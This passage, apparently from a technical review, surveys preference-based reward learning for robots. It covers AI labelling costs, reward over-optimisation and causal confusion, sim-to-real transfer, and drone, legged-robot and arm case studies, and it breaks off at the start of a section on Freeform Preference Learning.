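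Most of these models are trained to judge whether a robot succeeds at a task, but not the manner in which it does so. On RoboReward's scale, a plate dropped into the right place and a plate set down gently can both earn a 5. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a bowl while moving an object to its target. Even a perfect judge of success would not fix this. When Torne and colleagues trained table-setting policies using only success or failure as feedback, the robot learned where the plates go but often dropped them. Their annotators used 41 different labels for what they cared about when judging a robot serving toast.

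AI models can judge the manner in which a robot performs a task if someone first defines it. *R2S-Eval* has a vision-language model describe smoothness and visible contact before choosing between two videos. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a model learned named styles from labelled demonstrations and then recognised them in new tasks with 96.4% accuracy. Training on the model's labels raised the share of trials in which a physical robot followed the requested style from 52.5% to 92.5%. Shuffling the labels removed the benefit, so the improvement depended on their content. But people had to name the styles and label the first tasks, and no general model can determine which style a particular user prefers.

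### Does this remove the human work or move it?

The saving is clearest for recorded data. Chen estimates that RoboJev could judge 68,555 recorded attempts, 501 hours of video, in about five hours on one GPU, excluding the time to load and decode the video. The computing cost is about 19 cents per 1,000 judgements. A person taking 4 seconds per judgement would need over an hour to make that many. The TOPReward imitation experiment suggests that even an imperfect labeller is useful for sorting recorded attempts.

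For a single task on a physical robot, AI labels save much less human time. RoboReward's training runs lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per rollout, so a person supplying the rewards had to judge at least 86 rollouts. At 5 seconds each, 86 judgements take about 7 minutes, and someone was already there to reset the scene.

Checking the labeller could take longer, because a person would have to judge about 260 rollouts, three times as many as those 86, to measure an accuracy of around 78% to within 5 percentage points. The check is worthwhile if its result holds for many later tasks, but the evidence for that is weak. RoboJev's probabilities were off by an average of 3 points on the familiar arm and 15 points on other labs' videos, and Chen recommends using locally labelled examples to choose a threshold for each new setting.

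AI models can do only part of this checking. In FailBench, a majority vote of the three best models scored 78%, and the best model alone scored 76%. About a fifth of RoboJev's training examples have labels that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed on, but Chen warns that agreement does not remove errors the models share. People also have trouble judging from video, and one person who labelled 200 clips from public datasets for Chen's test found 65 too unclear to call. Someone standing beside the robot could have settled many of those cases by looking from another angle or tugging on the part.

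## What happens when the learned reward is wrong?

A reward model can predict more than 95% of labels correctly and still train a policy that nearly always fails. Training steers the policy towards whatever behaviour the model scores highest, including behaviour it overrates, which few labels cover. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, but two recent studies also found learned-reward failures on physical robots. Several remedies help, but none works reliably across tasks.

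### How a small error becomes a bad policy

Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup to a target. Out of every 1,000 behaviours it might try, 999 are ordinary attempts with true rewards from 0 to 10, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other one is a fast spin, which has a true reward of 0 but gets 12 from the model. On random pairs, the model is wrong only when it compares a spin with an ordinary attempt. These comparisons make up about 0.2% of pairs, so the model's accuracy is 99.8%. A set of 500 labelled pairs would contain one such comparison on average, and would contain none 37% of the time.

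A policy that fully maximises the predicted reward will spin, and earn a true reward of 0 instead of 10. Weaker optimisation is safer. If the software generates 10 behaviours and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, there is a 1% chance that they include a spin. With 1,000 behaviours, the chance is 63%. The predicted reward can't be used to detect this failure, because it is higher for a spin than for any other behaviour.

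The labels can also be wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot from the 2017 work that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The reward model had learned what the annotators preferred, but the annotators had misjudged the depth. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

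### Causal confusion

A reward model can learn the wrong reward even from correct labels. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 error-free, program-generated labels per task. They compared policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true reward.

| Simulated task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
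|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learning algorithm could solve all three tasks with the true reward, so it did not cause the failures. The learned rewards also scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones.

The researchers attribute this to causal confusion, in which a reward model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour in the labelled clips but is not what makes it good. In almost all the feeding clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so "the farther the spoon moves from front to back, the better" fit the labels about as well as "the closer the spoon is to the mouth, the better". The model learned something close to the first rule, so the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the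 clips contained a slight correlation between joint speed and reward, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it.

Irrelevant inputs, labelling errors and missing information generally made the confusion worse. In a separate feeding test, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model could no longer observe the food. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but spilled what was on it. This result is a particular concern for physical robots, because their sensors often miss something that people care about.

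The running Cheetah was an exception. With 7,140 or more labels, its learned reward roughly matched the true one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the reward depending almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received directly as an input. Running tasks like this are among the field's standard benchmarks, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a method avoids causal confusion.

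### Harder search and human labels

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found the same kind of failure with human labels. At every step, their simulated robot's planner generates 256 variations on the actions that a policy trained to imitate demonstrations would take. It scores each variation with the learned reward and combines them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A single setting controls how strongly it favours the best ones.

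One author labelled 300 pairs of drawer-opening clips, and 97.6% of the choices, excluding ties, matched the true ranking. With the gentlest search, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs. With much harder search, it failed in all 20, although the copied policy alone had opened the drawer in all 10 of its runs. On the Cheetah, with crowd labels, harder search lowered the true return from 480 to 262, whereas with the true reward it raised the return from 884 to 980. The planner used the simulator's exact physics, so these failures come from the learned reward, not from errors in predicting the robot's motion.

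With more labels (2,000, generated by a program), hard search became safe on the drawer task, but the return on a plate-sliding task still fell from 977 to 319.

A learned reward can also be poor without leading to an obvious exploit. Yang and colleagues compared rewards learned with the Bradley-Terry formula with the true rewards on two Walker tasks, running and flipping. The learned rewards bunched towards the middle of the range, and the resulting policies earned substantially less. They call this over-optimisation, but the reward model seems, at least in part, to have learned too little. Shrinking every reward by the same factor would not change which policy is best, so the harm must come from uneven distortion. Their method fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model. On the four-legged robot, it averaged 847, compared with 714 for a version that used a Bradley-Terry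 reward. A program supplied the labels for both.

### Failures on physical robots

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest physical example of an exploited reward. They trained a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer, using scores from Robometer, the general reward model described earlier. They then ran it on a Franka arm without further training. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's own measure of task completion. The table shows results from 120 physical trials per row.

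| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Robometer also looked accurate, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time in simulation. But most of the failures achieved little. When the failed rollout had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

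Luo and colleagues' explanation is that an outcome becomes more common in training if it scores higher than the rollouts it replaces. Opening the wrong drawer scores much higher than achieving nothing, so training turns some ineffective attempts into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures. The researchers used this rule to predict which of three simulated block-stacking layouts would go wrong. The rate of stacking the wrong object rose from 20% to 69% in that layout and did not rise in the other two.

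The corrected images in the last row show each rollout redrawn with every object the instruction doesn't mention in its original place. The policy then gets no extra reward for moving the wrong drawer. The correction removed the problem without new labels, but it requires a simulator that can redraw the scene.

In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a different failure, which they call catastrophic reward forgetting. It can happen when developers adapt a working reward model to a new preference. A few hundred new labels cover only a small part of what the robot can do, but retraining on them changes the rewards everywhere. In one simulation, they retrained a drawer-closing reward model on 200 labels that favoured approaching from the right. Rewards stayed high only in a narrow region, and a robot trained on them might push the table instead of the drawer.

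Their remedy is low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights W of each hidden layer and learns a small correction:

new weights = W + BA.

For a layer of 256 by 256 weights, B is 256 by 16 and A is 16 by 256. Training therefore adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 65,536, which limits how far the reward can move from the original. B starts at zero, so the new reward is initially identical to the old one.

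The researchers tested this on Spot, a four-legged robot that had learned in simulation to follow a person. They used 100 labels from a program to teach it, also in simulation, to stay on one side of the person, and then ran 20 physical trials per method. With the fully retrained reward model, Spot reached its position in 2 trials. With low-rank adaptation, it succeeded in 13 and had 2 near collisions. With SURF, which uses its own confident predictions as labels, it succeeded in 15 but had 8 near collisions.

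Low-rank adaptation can preserve performance on the old task but satisfy the new preference less well. On the simulated drawer with 200 labels, it earned a higher return on the original task than full retraining (3,576 against 2,971) but scored worse on the new preference (−94 against −18, where 0 is best). *Residual Reward Models* similarly keeps an existing reward and learns only a correction to add to it. On a physical Franka arm, this method reached high success rates in fewer steps than the alternatives.

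Neither of these physical failures involved human labels, and both policies learned in simulation. The wrong-object mistakes described earlier, which RoboReward reinforced on a Franka arm, arose during training on the robot, but an AI model supplied those rewards too.

### Ensembles, caution and fresh labels

One common defence is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately on the same task. Merk and colleagues used one for their drone. If five models score the spin at 12, 4, 3, 1 and 0, the average is 4 and the spin no longer beats a good attempt. This works only if the models make different mistakes. When every good clip shares the same accidental feature, all five models may learn to reward it. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, ensembles helped in some settings and did worse in others.

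Another defence is to limit how far the policy moves from behaviour that already works. Suppose the planner averages the best k of N candidate plans, and write e for the spread of the reward model's errors across all N. Bakshi and Bose prove that the true gain from choosing those plans is at least

predicted gain − e × √(N/k − 1).

With 256 plans, the possible loss is e if the planner averages the best half, but about 16e if it picks the single best plan. They estimated e from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own plans and used that estimate to decide how hard the planner should search. This was the safest fix they tested, but on the drawer and plate tasks it kept only 86% to 94% of the copied policy's return, so the robot would have done slightly better without planning.

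Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for straying from the labelled data, using a second network to measure the deviation. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit that network as well.

Collecting new labels on the policy's current behaviour has also had mixed results. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, labelling the planner's own rollouts helped most. Tien and colleagues added labels on ten new rollouts in each of 50 rounds, but their policy still performed poorly. The results may differ because the planner stays close to a competent policy, so the new labels have much less behaviour to cover.

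### Asking annotators for reasons

A label records which behaviour an annotator preferred but not why. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, attach a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, and the reward network turns each rollout into a list of the same length, φ. The method then splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason,

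(φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ,

and a remainder. In its stricter version, training makes the first part account for the annotator's choice and pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both rollouts' rewards.

In the simulated test, the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. When the researchers swapped the colours, a standard reward model's accuracy on picking fell from 98% to 54%. A model trained on both tasks without reasons for the labels reached 60%, and one trained with reasons reached 82%. With reasons for only a quarter of the labels, accuracy was still 78%. When the input was camera images, the standard model scored 17%, which means it was mostly choosing by colour. Adding reasons raised this to 71%.

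The reasons probably worked so well because the two tasks used opposite colours. The word "larger" doesn't specify what a larger cube looks like, so if the larger cube were red in every clip, the network could associate "larger" with red and still fit every label. Hwang and colleagues also generated all the reasons with a program. Real annotators might give vague reasons or leave out what influenced them.

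### Learning safety limits from preferences

Developers can also learn a separate safety limit instead of relying on one reward to cover both the task and safety. The policy then maximises its task reward while keeping its average penalty per rollout, for collisions for example, below a threshold. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn this penalty from labels that record which of two rollouts is safer and whether each is acceptable.

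A cost model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula can rank rollouts correctly and still get the size of their costs wrong. Suppose the limit on average cost is 20. Out of 100 rollouts, 90 cost 10 each and ten end in pile-ups that cost 150 each, so the true average is 24, above the limit. If the model estimates the cost of each pile-up at 60, its ranking is still correct, but its average is 15 and the policy appears safe.

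Li and colleagues correct for this by training the model to place unacceptable rollouts well above the threshold instead of just above it. On a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 20, the standard model led to a true cost of 27.0 and the corrected one to 18.5, with almost the same task return. Without fresh labels during training, the corrected model also exceeded the limit, at 22.7. All of this assumes that the labels are correct, and a limit on average cost still allows individual collisions.

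### What changes on hardware

A spinning arm is harmless in simulation, but on a physical robot it could damage the joints or hit someone. A feeding robot that reaches behind a person's head could injure them. Some remedies also become dangerous on a physical robot, because collecting fresh labels on a flawed policy requires the robot to run it, and training a safety model requires examples of unacceptable behaviour. Researchers can generate those examples in simulation, but then the labels describe simulated contact and motion.

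A physical robot therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on the learned reward. Spot has built-in collision avoidance, and Marta and colleagues counted a near collision whenever it took over from the policy. Collision avoidance can stop a robot from walking into a person even when the reward is wrong, but it would not stop an arm from opening the wrong drawer.

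## Can a policy trained on preferences in simulation work on a physical robot?

Several policies trained on preferences in simulation have worked on physical robots with no further training (zero-shot transfer), including on a small drone flying loops, a four-legged robot changing its gait and an arm stacking cubes. The evidence is weaker for arms than for drones and legged robots. In the two arm studies below, no person labelled the task the arm performed, and none of the tasks required delicate contact.

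### Where simulation and reality differ

A simulator predicts what happens next from the current situation x, the robot's command u and a list of physical properties e, such as masses and friction. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* course notes write the prediction and the real outcome as

simulated next situation = f_sim(x, u, e)

real next situation = f_real(x, u).

Any difference between the simulated and real states feeds into the simulator's next prediction, so small errors can grow over a rollout. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) separates this mismatch from its effect on a particular policy π. It measures the effect as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the policy's expected total reward. If success rate is the measure, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and 70% on the robot has a sim-to-real gap of 25 percentage points.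 A small gap does not show that a policy works, since one that always fails both in simulation and on the robot has a gap of zero.

Contact is one of the main sources of error in simulation. When a real gripper closes on an object, the surfaces deform, friction changes with sliding speed, and the object may stick, slip or come free. Simulators replace these effects with contact at single points, simplified friction formulas or virtual springs in order to run quickly, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip on the robot.

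Joints and motors add further errors. Real joints have play and damping that simulated joints often lack. Motor torque also depends on battery voltage, so a drone with a partly drained battery can't accelerate as hard as its simulated copy. Delay adds error too, because an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 4 centimetres during a 40-millisecond delay between the camera image and the motors' response.

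Sensing is the other large difference, because a physical robot has to estimate from noisy cameras the object positions that a simulator supplies exactly.

Training can exploit errors in the simulator just as it exploits errors in a learned reward. If the simulator lets an arm lift a cube by barely touching one edge, the policy may learn that grasp.

### The usual remedies

The most common remedy is domain randomisation, in which the policy trains on many versions of the simulator with different physical properties. It then maximises

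average over e of J_e(π),

where J_e is the expected total reward when the properties are e. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company trained one network to control thousands of simulated humanoids, each with slightly different properties, on varied terrain and with trips and shoves. Ten physical robots then walked using that network without adjustment. Figure also corrected motor errors on the robot with a fast torque controller. The reward was hand-written, with no preference labels.

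Randomisation can make a policy overcautious. The grip force needed to hold an object is inversely proportional to the friction coefficient. If training varies the coefficient from 0.4 to 1.0 and the policy can't infer its value, it has to grip every object hard enough to hold the most slippery one, which takes 2.5 times the force that the least slippery one needs.

A 2026 lecture at Stanford describes a way to avoid this on walking robots. A teacher policy first trains with information that only the simulator has, such as the exact friction and terrain. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only recent sensor readings, from which it can infer how slippery the ground is.

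System identification adjusts the simulator to match the robot. Engineers record the robot's movements and choose the properties e that minimise

sum over steps of |real next situation − f_sim(x, u, e)|².

*Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) used motion-capture recordings of a real robot to tune two popular simulators, and both performed better than with generic settings. According to the newsletter *Randomize, Identify, or Dream*, a 2025 method called SPI-Active collects recordings by moving the robot into situations where the simulator predicts worst, which reduced walking errors by 42% to 63% compared with passive recording.

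Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the physical robot. For a policy trained on preferences, this requires a reward for physical rollouts.

### What preferences add to the problem

In zero-shot transfer, only the policy runs on the robot. The reward model is used only in the simulator, so noise from the robot's cameras can't affect its scores. But the policy still has any flaws it learned in simulation because the annotators failed to notice them.

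Annotators judge a rendering, which shows movement but not force, so they won't favour a gentler grip if the simulated object can't bend or break. Rapidly alternating motor commands can also be hard to see, because the simulated arm's inertia smooths out the movement. On a physical arm, the same commands could cause vibration, heat and wear.

Engineers usually handle these hidden problems with explicit penalties. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with a hand-written reward for a four-legged robot that penalises joint torque, joint acceleration and abrupt changes in command. MAPL's own labels come from a language model that compares numerical records of two rollouts separately on speed tracking, stability and smoothness. These records can reveal jerky commands that a person watching a clip would miss. But the three criteria don't explicitly include torque, and the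 researchers tested the policies only in simulation.

The reward model can also give wrong rewards if developers use it for fine-tuning on the robot, because it was trained in simulation, often with exact object positions. Suppose it gives a high reward only when a cube is within 1 centimetre of its target. If the position estimated from the robot's cameras is off by 2 centimetres, the model can give a high reward for a miss or a low one for a success.

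Human labels may have an advantage over a simulated teacher, but only when the simulator's errors are visible. A person may reject a clip in which an arm passes through a table or lifts a cube without gripping it, whereas a program that only adds up the benchmark reward would not.

### A drone trained on 1,000 labels

Merk and colleagues provide the most detailed case of human preferences carried from simulation to a physical robot. Their 220-gram drone had to fly powerloops, a continuous series of vertical loops. For comparison, they wrote a shaped reward, meaning one that guides the policy at every step:

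0.5 × speed along the circle − 3 × distance from the circle's plane − penalties for jerky commands.

Their method, REC, trains five reward networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. At each step of a segment, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the five predicted rewards. It adds up the means to get μ for the segment, and adds up the squared standard deviations to get σ². The probability that an annotator prefers segment A is then

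P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 like the logistic function. Suppose μ is 3 for A and 2 for B. If both segments have a σ of 0.5, the predicted probability is 0.92. If both have a σ of 2, it is only 0.64. The Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.73 in both cases because it ignores the networks' uncertainty.

Adding up squared deviations assumes that the errors at different steps are independent. This is doubtful, because neighbouring steps look alike and a network that overrates one will probably overrate the next. With a deviation of 0.05 at each of 62 steps, σ is about 0.4 if the errors are independent but 3.1 if they are perfectly correlated. REC may therefore underestimate the uncertainty for whole segments.

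REC also gives the policy a bonus for visiting situations where the networks disagree. The bonus is random and averages about 0.8 times the standard deviation of their predictions. It encourages the drone to try unfamiliar manoeuvres, which is harmless in simulation but could crash a physical drone. Before each round of reward training, REC resets the network that predicts the newest labels worst, to keep the five networks from becoming too similar.

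The table shows the effect of adding these parts one at a time. Each score is the average of three training runs, with the standard deviation across runs. A program supplied 1,000 labels for each preference-based row.

| Training method | Drone powerloop | Simulated two-legged walking |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432 ± 191 | 931 ± 12 |
| Standard preference learning | 239 ± 158 | 719 ± 9 |
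| With the probabilistic formula | 281 ± 187 | 778 ± 66 |
| With the bonus as well | 154 ± 174 | 829 ± 56 |
| With resetting as well (REC) | 382 ± 81 | 815 ± 43 |

On the drone task, REC reached 88.4% of the score obtained with the shaped reward, while standard preference learning reached 55.2%. But this difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so the size of the advantage is uncertain after only three runs. The gain on the walking task was smaller but more certain, because results varied much less between runs. Merk and colleagues attribute the variation on the drone task to exploration, because many policies never got past an initial half-flip.

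These percentages come from simulated flight, with labels generated by a program. The human labels came from a separate experiment with one annotator. The 60.7% agreement mentioned earlier, which excludes ties, is more striking because this annotator had also written the shaped reward. The reward was higher for the clip the annotator preferred in 561 pairs and for the other clip in 363, and the annotator called the remaining 76 ties.

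Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula missed qualities such as smoothness and timing. Unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the disagreement, and ordinary inconsistency probably explains only part of it. If the annotator had shared the formula's preferences and made mistakes at the 12% rate estimated earlier for robot-arm clips, the two would have agreed on 88% of pairs. But the software chose some pairs because the reward networks disagreed about them, and such pairs may be harder to judge. The annotator never labelled the same pair twice, so the study has no direct measure of inconsistency.

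The annotator could also have missed something that the formula measured. The shaped reward penalises jerky commands, and Merk and colleagues acknowledge that a viewer can't perceive rotation rates or energy use. The 60.7% therefore shows that the annotator's choices and the formula were based on different things, but not that the annotator's choices were always better.

The researchers then flew four policies on the physical drone with no further training. One had learned from the shaped reward, one from standard preference learning with a program's labels, one from REC with a program's labels and one from REC with human labels. All four flew continuous powerloops. The drone also flew a vertical figure-eight, for which the researchers had written no reward, using a policy trained with human labels.

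These flights are good evidence that preference-trained policies can transfer, including one trained on human labels. They don't show which method transfers best. Even standard preference learning, which scored much lower in simulation, produced a policy that flew the loops. The researchers published photographs and video of the flights but didn't report how many attempts succeeded, so a policy that succeeds half the time could look the same as one that never fails.

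The drone was also a favourable case. It touches nothing in flight, and its simulator's thrust model was corrected using flight data. The policy received the drone's position, speed and orientation as numbers, so it didn't have to interpret camera images.

### Adding a learned correction to a simple reward

*Residual Reward Models* reports results on a physical arm as counts. The method adds a learned correction to a simple reward, r₀, which an engineer or a language model might write. The correction network takes the value of r₀ as one of its inputs, and its output stays between −1 and 1. For pushing and picking up a cube, r₀ was the negative distance between the gripper and the cube, so it rewarded the arm for approaching the cube but not for pushing or lifting it.

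The researchers trained policies in the PyBullet simulator and ran them on a Franka arm without further training. The cameras located the cube using a marker printed on it. The table compares the method with PEBBLE, which it builds on, after equal amounts of simulated training.

| Task | Simulated steps | PEBBLE, physical success | Residual reward, physical success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
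| Reach | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Push | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick up and reach | 600,000 | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Pick up and reach | 800,000 | 0.0% | 95.0% |

On reaching and pushing, the residual reward mostly saves training time, and PEBBLE eventually performs almost as well. On the third task, PEBBLE probably never learned to pick up the cube in simulation, so its 0% doesn't show how well its policies transfer. The number of trials is unclear because the researchers describe 100 episodes per figure, but 100 pass-or-fail results can't average 33.3%, while 60 could.

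A program supplied all the labels for these tasks, at a rate of 50 per 5,000 steps. By 800,000 steps, the policies had therefore used 8,000 labels, which would take a person about nine hours at 4 seconds each. The researchers also tested the method with human labels, but only in simulation.

Adding penalties for force and energy, which annotators can't see, to the simple reward may not be enough, because the learned correction can override that reward. In one simulated test, the researchers reversed the sign of r₀, so that it rewarded the opposite of what they wanted, and the method still reached 100% success. Labels that ignore force could cancel a force penalty in the same way, so the robot would still need separate limits on torque.

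### Choosing a gait for a four-legged robot

Preferences can also select from behaviours that the robot has already learned. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, trained one policy in the Isaac Gym simulator to follow a list of five numbers. Two set the robot's speed and pitch, and the other three select a trot, a pace or a bound. They trained it on random settings so that it learned the whole range, then ran it on Pupper v3, a small physical robot.

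A user describes a behaviour, such as "playful", and GPT-4 proposes four settings. The user watches the robot try each one and ranks them, which gives six pairwise comparisons. The software looks for the five numbers that best explain the ranking under the Bradley-Terry formula. To get more data from these comparisons, it assumes the ranking also holds for short pieces of each rollout. The policy runs with the new numbers immediately, without retraining.

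In simulated tests where a program supplied the labels, the mean squared error between the chosen settings and an expert's was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when the four candidates were random and 0.82 when the language model chose the settings alone. Eleven people who watched videos preferred the method's behaviour in 76% of comparisons. In a live study of about 20 minutes, five people each described two behaviours and ranked four candidates. They rated the results 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.0 for preference learning from random candidates.

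Five people is a small sample, and they rated how well the movement matched the description, not how often the robot stumbled. Still, the design avoids much of the transfer problem, because a hand-written reward teaches the robot to walk and the user's choices only change the settings. That reward can also include penalties for things viewers don't see. But users can't ask for anything outside the range the policy has learned. For example, they can't ask the robot to place its feet more softly, because no setting controls that.

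### Reusing labels from other tasks

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent transfer to a robot arm. Its method uses 100 human labels on each of a few simulated tasks to train a policy for a new task that nobody has labelled.

1. A network turns each segment into a list of numbers. Subtracting one segment's list from the other's describes how the two differ, for example in how directly the arm approaches an object.
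2. The software matches unlabelled pairs from the new task with labelled pairs that differ in a similar way. Each new pair takes the label with the most support among its matches.
3. Each label gets a weight equal to its share of that support × exp(−D/D₀). D measures how unfamiliar the new pair is, and D₀ is the average for the old tasks. A label with 80% support on a pair of average familiarity gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.29.
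4. The weighted labels train a reward model, and the policy learns from it in simulation as in PEBBLE.

To prepare the policies for the physical arm, the researchers randomised mass, friction, joint damping and contact properties, along with sensor noise and delay. On a Kinova arm, PrefO2O succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at stacking cubes and 6 of 10 at picking up an object and placing it in a container. PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw states and actions, succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at stacking and 1 of 10 at the container task.

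The combined result of 13 successes against 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. But PEARL also did worse in simulation, so its policies may have been weaker before they reached the robot. The researchers report no physical test without randomisation, so the contribution of randomisation is unknown. The human labels came from other simulated tasks, so the result doesn't show whether people would like the way the arm stacks cubes.

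### Will simulation carry robot reinforcement learning?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder (2026) argues that policies trained in simulation will work on physical robots. He expects robot models to develop as language models did, first through large-scale imitation, then through reinforcement learning. He thinks imitation alone leaves robots unreliable, and that people can't keep correcting a model by hand on every new task until it is good enough. He has "a high degree of confidence" that developers will instead recreate real situations in a traditional physics simulator, train the policy there and then use it on the robot.

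In simulation, thousands of robots can practise at once and a crash damages no hardware. Companies are also investing in the approach. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many simulated variations for training and testing. World Labs has a commercial interest in the idea because it acquired the firm that built the system.

The main objection is that success at walking may not carry over to other tasks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, accepts that Figure's approach worked but argues that it works less well for many other tasks. Contact is a large part of the reason. Aljalbout and colleagues consider simplified contact models a particular problem for manipulation, where success depends on exactly how surfaces meet. A walking robot can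 often recover when a foot slips slightly, but a peg that catches on the edge of its hole may never go in.

However, a simulator doesn't have to be exact to be useful. *Discussion and Open Problems*, a companion page to the survey, argues that reducing the performance lost in transfer matters more in practice than reproducing the physics. A policy that handles a range of friction values may work even if none of them is right. The survey also cites successful transfers in contact-rich tasks, including assembly, so contact makes simulation harder to use but doesn't rule it out.

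The preference studies are consistent with both positions. They show policies transferring to a drone, to legged robots and to arms that handle rigid cubes, but they include no cloth, fragile objects or tight insertions. Vedder's approach doesn't need people to compare clips for tasks like opening a drawer, because a simulator can check whether the drawer is open. Human judgement matters more for how the robot does the job, and for gentle handling that depends on contact forces, which simulators model poorly and annotators can't see.

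## Can a robot learn from preferences on the hardware itself?

Robots can learn from preferences on the hardware itself, but not with the training loop that the simulated benchmarks use. Researchers have used human judgements to improve how physical arms set a table, fold shorts and peel potatoes. They started with policies trained on demonstrations, reused recorded data, and limited how far the policy could move from behaviour that already worked. Some comparisons used only five trials per method, so small differences between methods mean little.

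### Why the benchmark recipe does not carry over

The training loop used in benchmarks needs too much practice for a physical robot. Preference-based methods often train for up to a million time steps on one Meta-World task. A physical arm taking ten actions per second would have to move continuously for 28 hours to collect a million steps, and for another 28 each time the experiment was repeated. On-policy algorithms such as PPO, a common choice in simulation, need even more practice because they learn only from the current policy's rollouts and then discard them. Torne and colleagues consider PPO too wasteful for physical robots. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) favours off-policy algorithms, like PEBBLE's, when practice is expensive.

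Exploration is also riskier on hardware. An untrained policy acts almost at random, and PEBBLE rewards it for reaching unfamiliar situations, which for a physical arm include hitting the table. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) list unstable contact, stress on the hardware and failures that the robot can't undo as risks.

Someone also has to put the objects back after every rollout, unless the robot can do it. *Physical AI* describes SERL, a system that learned to assemble parts, route cables and move objects in 25 to 50 minutes, with near-perfect success. SERL reused old data, computed its rewards automatically and trained separate policies to reset the scene. Reinforcement learning on a robot can therefore be fast, but SERL did not learn from preferences. A reward model trained on a few hundred labels is less dependable than an automatic check that a part is in place.

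One way around these obstacles is to train in simulation and use the robot only for the final test. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu et al., 2025) did this for four tasks on a UR5 arm. The method selects pairs of clips for people to compare in which the gripper clearly moves, and in different directions, because these are easier to judge. It also gives the policy a bonus for visiting gripper positions that are common in the labelled clips but rare in the policy's recent experience. For example, if a position makes up 10% of the labelled data and 2% of recent experience, the ratio used to compute the bonus is 5.

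The researchers rebuilt the four tasks in simulation to match their real set-up, trained the policies there and ran them on the arm without fine-tuning. Markers and a depth camera supplied the objects' positions. The table gives success rates in simulation and on the arm. MRN and RUNE are earlier methods, and QPA is Hu and colleagues' method of collecting preferences only on recent rollouts.

| Task | PEBBLE | MRN | RUNE | MRN with RUNE | QPA | SENIOR (with MRN) |
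|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 95% → 50% | 95% → 55% | 100% → 40% | 100% → 40% | 100% → 30% | 100% → 85% |
| Close door | 95% → 45% | 95% → 80% | 100% → 65% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 95% | 100% → 100% |
| Open box | 80% → 30% | 85% → 35% | 80% → 40% | 90% → 55% | 90% → 35% | 90% → 90% |
| Close box | 50% → 10% | 60% → 30% | 60% → 30% | 65% → 35% | 80% → 35% | 100% → 60% |

SENIOR did best or tied for best on every physical task, over 20 trials each. But Ni and colleagues tested only the best policy from several training runs, so a typical run might do worse. In their benchmark experiments, a program supplied the labels. Training had already ended before the physical tests, so the arm's failures could not improve the policy. For example, QPA's policy opened every simulated door but only 30% of real ones, and nobody labelled the failed attempts for further training.

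### Freeform Preference Learning

Torne and colleagues trained on physical rollouts. Their method, Freeform Preference Learning, addresses two problems. A single "which is better?" label is ambiguous for a long task, and collecting thousands of rollouts to make up for that ambiguity is impractical on a physical robot.

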